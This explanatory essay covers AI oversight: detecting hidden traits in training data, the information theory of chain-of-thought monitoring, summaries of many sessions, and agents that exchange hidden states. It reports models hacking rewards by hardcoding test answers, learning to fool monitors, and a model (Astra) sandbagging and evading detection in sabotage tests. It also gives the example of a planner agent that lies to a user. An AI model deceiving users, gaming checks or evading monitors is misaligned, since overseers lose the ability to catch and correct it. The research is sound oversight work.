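If the numbers contain information about a preference, one should be able to recover the preference from them. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) show why for a teacher that gets its trait from a system prompt. They measure how well the original model predicts the teacher's numbers when given a different prompt. Its average log-loss is higher when its probabilities differ from the teacher's. Under mild conditions, different prompts lead to different probabilities, so only the teacher's own prompt gives the lowest loss. With unlimited unfiltered data and a perfect search, one could recover that prompt exactly.

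A real search has too many possible prompts to try them all. Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, first replaces the system prompt with adjustable embeddings and tunes them until the model predicts the numbers well. It then asks the model to state its system prompt in words, and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. In 18 of 20 tests, the resulting prompt named the right animal. Seven established methods never named it, including one in which GPT-5.4-mini read examples from the data and suggested prompts.

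SALVE also recovered the animal from data that hardly changed the student. Two Llama models showed little sign of the teacher's preference after ordinary training on the teacher's numbers. The preference appeared when Hu and colleagues added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt or trained only the student's embeddings. The data had contained the information, but ordinary training had failed to extract it.

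Inspecting training data therefore filters out only the information that the inspector can find. A person, GPT-5.4-mini and a student model in training differ in how much of the information they can use. Even a complete description of the data may not help a person predict what a student will learn from it. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher model's numbers with random draws that matched only how often each number came first in the teacher's answers. In Pythia models, 40% to 92% of the transfer survived, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo. An inspector could measure those frequencies exactly without realising that they would make a student prefer elephants.

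Student models also differ in how readily they acquire a preference from a teacher. In Tang and colleagues' experiments with next-token probabilities, a Pythia model taken from early in its original training could pass on a preference to more fully trained models but acquired almost no preference from them.

Selecting data can introduce a trait even when every document is genuine. Hu and colleagues used a method called Logit-Linear Selection to choose 25,000 pairs of answers from 740,000 in an existing dataset. The method kept the pairs in which a secret prompt, such as an instruction to flatter the user, most increased a small model's preference for the better-rated answer. Training on the selected pairs made that model and four others more sycophantic, and selecting with a different secret prompt made them more harmful. The choice of which pairs to keep can carry more than 150,000 bits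 of information, even though the selector wrote nothing and a reviewer who read the pairs one at a time could approve them all.

For almost all of these students, at least one of SALVE's three attempts revealed the trait clearly enough for a language model to identify it. SALVE was much less reliable when researchers had given the teacher its preference by changing its internal activations instead of its prompt. Developers can use SALVE to find some hidden traits before training, but finding none doesn't prove that the data is safe.

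## What can an overseer learn from a filtered record?

Screening training data can't determine how a finished model will behave, so developers also monitor it in use. What an overseer can learn depends on the record the system's designers provide.

Suppose the user asks the planner to move Tuesday's meeting to Friday if everyone is free. The calendar shows that Ben is busy on Friday. The planner moves the meeting anyway and tells the user that everyone is free. An overseer might get any of these records:

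| Record | What it contains | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | The calendar lookup and its result, the move, the message to the user | That the message was false |
| Full reasoning | "Ben is busy, but asking him would take too long" | Why the planner sent it, if the planner wrote its reason down |
| Summary of the reasoning | "Checked the calendar and chose Friday" | Roughly which steps the planner took |
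| Summary of many sessions | In 12 of 40 moves, someone the planner had called free was busy | Whether the case belongs to a pattern |

The reasoning in the second row is a *chain of thought*, the text a language model writes before its answer or action. It may contain things that the actions don't, though it isn't a full account of the model's computation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that training rewards a reasoning model mainly for its final answers and shapes the reasoning only indirectly. The reasoning may therefore include things the model has been trained to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave.

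### How much the reasoning can add

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, set a limit on what a monitor can gain by reading the reasoning. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the output and Y the attribute that the monitor looks for, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. Their model is

X → Z, (X, Z) → O, (X, O) → Y.

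Anwar and colleagues' analysis assumes that the prompt leads to the reasoning, that the two together lead to the output, and that the attribute depends only on the prompt and the output. The last assumption fits a question such as whether the planner's message was false, if the prompt includes the calendar's contents, but not whether the planner lied on purpose, which concerns how it arrived at the message. They say it is unclear whether their analysis covers attributes of the model or its computation, such as whether the model is aware of its situation.

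Now compare two ideal monitors, one that reads only the prompt and one that also reads the reasoning. If δ is the gain in accuracy from the reasoning, then

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y;Z|X)),

with information in nats. The proof compares the probabilities that the two monitors give to the values of Y. Their highest probabilities cannot differ by more than the total difference between the two sets. Pinsker's inequality limits that total to √(2D), where D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Averaged over prompts and reasoning, D becomes the mutual information.

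For example, suppose cheating and honest programs are equally likely, so the prompt-only monitor is right half the time. If the reasoning carries 0.082 nats about which kind a program is, the bound is √0.164, or about 0.40, so accuracy can rise from 50% to at most 90%.

This limit is looser than necessary. Fano's inequality, which Anwar and colleagues also apply, limits the same monitor to 70% accuracy. The proof of the looser limit loses a factor of two because it doesn't use the fact that two sets of probabilities can differ at any one value by at most half their total difference. Using that fact tightens the bound to √(I(Y;Z|X)/2), which also gives 70% here. High accuracy requires much more information. By Fano's inequality, 70% accuracy requires at least 0.12 bits (the same 0.082 nats), 90% requires 0.53 and 99% requires 0.92, out of a possible 1 bit.

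### Informative reasoning that doesn't help

Reasoning can reveal a lot about the output and still be useless to a monitor. The chain rule gives

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|X,Y).

The left side is how much the reasoning reveals about the whole output, and only the first term on the right concerns the attribute. In an example from Anwar and colleagues, the reasoning describes a correct recursive algorithm, but whether the program crashes depends on a detail that the model chooses only when it writes the code. If a model needs its reasoning to do a task, the left side must be positive, but the first term on the right can still be zero.

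Under the same assumptions, an ideal monitor that reads the output does at least as well as one that reads the reasoning, because nothing else gives information about Y once the prompt and output are known. A real monitor may do better with the reasoning, which can contain more usable information. For example, a sentence about hardcoding the expected answers is easier to spot than the hardcoded answers themselves in 200 lines of code.

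Anwar and colleagues also divide a real monitor's error into two parts. An ideal reader of the reasoning would work out which outputs are likely to follow and then judge each of them. A real monitor has only an approximation q to the model's output probabilities π, and an approximation v to the correct judgement g. Its accuracy falls short of the ideal by at most √(2ε), where

ε ≤ E[D(π‖q)] + E[D(g‖v)].

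The first term is the *information gap*, which arises when the monitor misreads the reasoning. The second is the *elicitation error*, which would remain even if the monitor could predict the output perfectly. Suppose the planner's reasoning contains "use the standard reply for Friday", and that reply contains the claim that everyone is free. If the monitor can't predict that the output will contain this claim, the error is an information gap. If it can, but classifies the claim as a harmless simplification, the error is an elicitation error.

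Training a monitor on examples from the model it watches can reduce the information gap, while using a stronger monitor or asking a clearer question can reduce the elicitation error. A monitor that uses the watched model's output probabilities has no information gap, though it may still judge badly. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for current models, which have little ability to encode their reasoning.

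### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Training pressure can make reasoning less informative to a monitor. Anwar and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding a reward for reasoning that predicts the output. For each prompt x, the model writes 16 answers, each with its own reasoning. The reward for answer oᵢ with reasoning zᵢ depends on

Îᵢ = log π(oᵢ|zᵢ,x) − log((1/16) Σ π(oᵢ|z_k,x)),

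where the sum runs over all 16 pieces of reasoning. The value is high when an answer is much more probable after its own reasoning than after the others. He and colleagues used an estimate of the same form for summaries. The method needs no labels that show which answers cheat, but it targets I(O;Z|X), which can rise without any gain in I(Y;Z|X).

They tested it in three environments where a model could earn the task reward by cheating:

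- In MBPP, the model writes short Python programs. It sees two of the three tests and can cheat by writing their expected answers into the program.
- In BigMath, it solves hard mathematics problems, but a faulty checker also accepts any negative number.
- In Lean4, it translates mathematical statements into the language of the proof checker Lean. The reward requires only valid code, so a meaningless statement can pass.

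The models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. A monitor of the same size read the prompt and the reasoning and judged whether the model was cheating. In some runs, the model also earned a reward when the monitor judged it honest.

| Environment and reward | Monitor correct | Answers that cheat | Answers truly correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MBPP, task | 92% | 96% | 3% |
| MBPP, task and monitor | 28% | 72% | 25% |
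| MBPP, task, monitor and information | 89% | 12% | 71% |
| BigMath, task | 32% | 99% | 1% |
| BigMath, task and monitor | 6% | 97% | 1% |
| BigMath, task, monitor and information | 94% | 1% | 19% |
| Lean4, task | 16% | 85% | 14% |
| Lean4, task and monitor | 1% | 98% | 1% |
| Lean4, task, monitor and information | 51% | 26% | 23% |

The information reward greatly reduced cheating in all three environments. The rate of correct answers came fairly close to the 78%, 24% and 34% that models reached when Anwar and colleagues rewarded only truly correct work.

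The monitor's accuracy is weaker evidence, because it depends on how often the model cheats. With the information reward, a monitor that labeled every answer honest would have been right about 88% of the time on MBPP, 99% on BigMath and 74% on Lean4. The real monitor scored 89%, 94% and 51%, so these figures don't show that it could catch the cheating that remained.

Anwar and colleagues also used a method from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), in which a language model scores reasoning from 0 to 4 on how easy it is to follow and, separately, on how fully it covers the steps to the answer. Adding the information reward to the other two rewards raised coverage from 1.7 to 2.6 on MBPP and from 1.0 to 2.5 on Lean4. Coverage barely changed on BigMath, from 3.27 to 3.33, although the monitor had been wrong about nearly every answer before the change. Scores for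 how easy the reasoning was to follow were close to 4 throughout, even where the model cheated on almost every answer. Reasoning can therefore look clear and complete and still not match the answer that follows it.

A model could earn the information reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. On Lean4, 53% of the reasoning traces contained the complete final answer, but deleting the copied passages hardly changed the monitor's accuracy. A more serious weakness is that the reward uses the model's own probabilities, so reasoning that only the model can interpret may earn as much as plain reasoning. In a fourth environment, with simple equations, one of five runs with a smaller model had its highest information estimate when the monitor couldn't follow the reasoning, though the model also failed at the equations. Calculating the reward with another model's probabilities might help, but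 Anwar and colleagues didn't test this.

### Actions, reasoning or both

*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, directly compares different records using a score that doesn't depend on how often a model misbehaves. The score is the share of cases with the target property that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of cases without it that the monitor doesn't flag. A monitor that flags nothing scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25. The monitor, GPT-5 Thinking, read either the reasoning alone, the actions alone (including tool results and final answers), or everything.

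The monitor did much better with the reasoning alone than with the actions alone, and it generally did best with everything. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) adds that a monitor's score rose faster with more computation when it could read the reasoning.

These results are consistent with the theorem that an ideal reader of the output never does worse. Real monitors aren't ideal and find the reasoning easier to use. Many of the tests also concern attributes that the output doesn't determine, which the theorem doesn't cover. Some of them measure whether a hint in the prompt influenced the answer, but the record of actions looks the same whether the model chose the answer because of the hint or would have chosen it anyway.

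Even the researchers can't tell which individual answers the hint caused in such a test. Suppose a model picks the hinted option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. If the hint never discourages that choice, the hint accounts for at least (85 − 25)/85, or 71%, of the matching answers. Guan and colleagues give a monitor full marks for sensitivity if it flags at least this share. The true share may be higher. It is 94% if the model follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses among four options, so a monitor can get full marks and still miss some cases.

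Reading a model's reasoning helps an overseer less when misbehaviour needs no planning. In one set of tasks, the tools failed and the model could claim to have finished anyway. Guan and colleagues found false claims in these tasks with no sign of deception in the reasoning, probably because such a lie takes little thought.

Other comparisons also suggest that an overseer learns less from actions alone. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026), access to an agent's reasoning helped when it mentioned a hidden task that the tool calls didn't reveal. The paper's main monitors still read only actions, because reasoning may be missing or misleading. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) also reports much lower scores for actions alone. In several examples, the reasoning linked the final answer to a cue in the prompt, but the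 answer itself omitted that link.

An overseer can sometimes get more information by asking follow-up questions. After models had answered, OpenAI asked them questions such as whether they had used a hint, and kept their original reasoning in context. Monitors improved when they could read the reasoning that followed these questions, and improved less when they got only the new answers. OpenAI calls these results preliminary.

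There is less evidence about summaries of reasoning. Guan and colleagues excluded the Claude 4 models and the Gemini 2.5 and 3 models because their providers shared only summarised reasoning. By Blackwell's theorem, an ideal monitor never does better with a summary made from the reasoning alone than with the reasoning itself, though a weak monitor might find the summary easier to use. A summary that tells users what the planner is doing could easily omit the half-sentence about Ben.

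### GPT-6 Astra

The same kind of record can be less useful when a new model produces it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better able to control its reasoning and less likely to write down incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitors, it could underperform on tests undetected and sometimes escaped notice in sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid messages in unrelated text, and reported that it violated safety restrictions less often than Sol.

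The overview says these findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. However, *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card as also reporting decreases on OpenAI's standard evaluations. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the card also reports "significantly lower full-context monitorability" for Astra than for Sol at most output lengths. If "full-context" means that the monitor read everything, seeing the model's actions didn't make up for what was missing from its reasoning.

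Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra uses a *looped* design, which runs some of the same layers repeatedly to allow more computation between written tokens. The safety experts it cites worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique so far that people could no longer read how models reason. The study of looped models gives limited evidence on this, from a model with 1.4 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. On some tasks, more loops reduced the scores for actions alone more than the scores for reasoning, and the reasoning was still the better record.

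OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an automatic monitor that covers all internal use of Astra with tools, including the model's reasoning, and alerts people who can stop the work. The monitor acts as a filter for those people because they depend on it to raise a case.

### Summaries of many sessions

Some misuse is visible only across many sessions. In October 2024, Anthropic released a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A user who asks it to click on an advertisement might be testing a web page or committing click fraud, which cheats advertisers with false clicks. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues look for such misuse by having a model summarise each interaction and then summarise the summaries. They describe the method as promising but early research.

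An overseer can learn much more from several sessions than from one. Suppose one account in 1,000 commits click fraud, and a session from such an account is three times as likely as a session from any other account to include a request to click on an advertisement. One session with this request raises the chance of fraud from 0.1% to 0.3%. Ten such sessions in a row raise it to 98%, if the sessions are independent once the account's purpose is known.

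The second stage can find this pattern only if the session summaries mention the advertisements. Engineers can tell the summariser to look for known kinds of harm, but a narrow instruction makes the summariser more likely to omit evidence of unexpected harms. Clio, which groups conversations from many users, has the same difficulty.

Counts across sessions can still be useful if the summariser makes occasional mistakes. If it wrongly reported a busy colleague in 5% of the planner's moves, it would make about two false reports in 40 moves, far fewer than 12. But if it misread the calendar of everyone who works part-time, the count could be badly wrong. Even an accurate count can't show whether the planner misled the user about Ben, so the overseer needs access to the original session.

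### Agents that exchange hidden states

All these records contain text, but agents don't have to communicate in text. For each token, a transformer stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, at each attention layer in a *KV cache*, and uses them when it processes later tokens. Normally an agent writes a message, and the next agent reads it and builds its own cache. *Agent Primitives* (2026) describes a method in which the next agent instead joins the sender's cache to the cache of its own instructions, renumbers the positions and continues from there. The paper uses this method only between copies of the same model, so that the numbers have the same meaning for both.

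*Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) lists several alternatives. Some systems pass on embeddings or hidden states, and one, C2C, converts one model's cache for use in another. The paper's own method, KITE, sends only a single layer's cache to reduce the amount of data.

*KVMARK* (2026) reports that direct exchange of hidden states has consistently improved accuracy over text on mathematics, common sense and programming benchmarks, without extra training. Some of this gain may come from the receiver having more information, since a cache can give it everything the sender read, while a text message usually contains only what the sender chose to write. A fair test would therefore compare hidden states with a text system that also forwards the sender's full context.

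Because a cache is so complete, sharing it can defeat a filter. If the reader model passed its cache to the planner, the planner would also receive the colleague's account of her operation, which a two-field message would have left out.

The overseer's log would contain numbers instead of sentences. A cache with 32 layers, 2,048 stored numbers per layer and 16 bits per number takes about a million bits for each token, while the token itself takes about 17. Someone with the right model may be able to recover a text from its cache. But some systems also let a model reason by feeding its hidden states back into itself without choosing any words. That part of the reasoning has no original text to recover, so an overseer would have to learn what the numbers mean.

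In principle, an overseer could learn more from a record that includes a model's internal activations than from text alone. Anwar and colleagues prove that an ideal monitor that reads both the written reasoning Z_T and the activations Z_L is at least as accurate as one that reads only Z_T, with a gain of at most √(2I(Y;Z_L|X,Z_T)). A real monitor that can't interpret activations gains nothing from them. Guan and colleagues use their scores for monitors that see only actions as a baseline for how well monitoring would work if models stopped reasoning in readable text.

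*When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) mentions hybrid systems that exchange both text and hidden states to keep more control. An overseer can read the text, but it is a reliable record only if it reflects what the receiver uses. If the planner acts mainly on the hidden states, the text could be accurate and still omit the reason for the planner's action.
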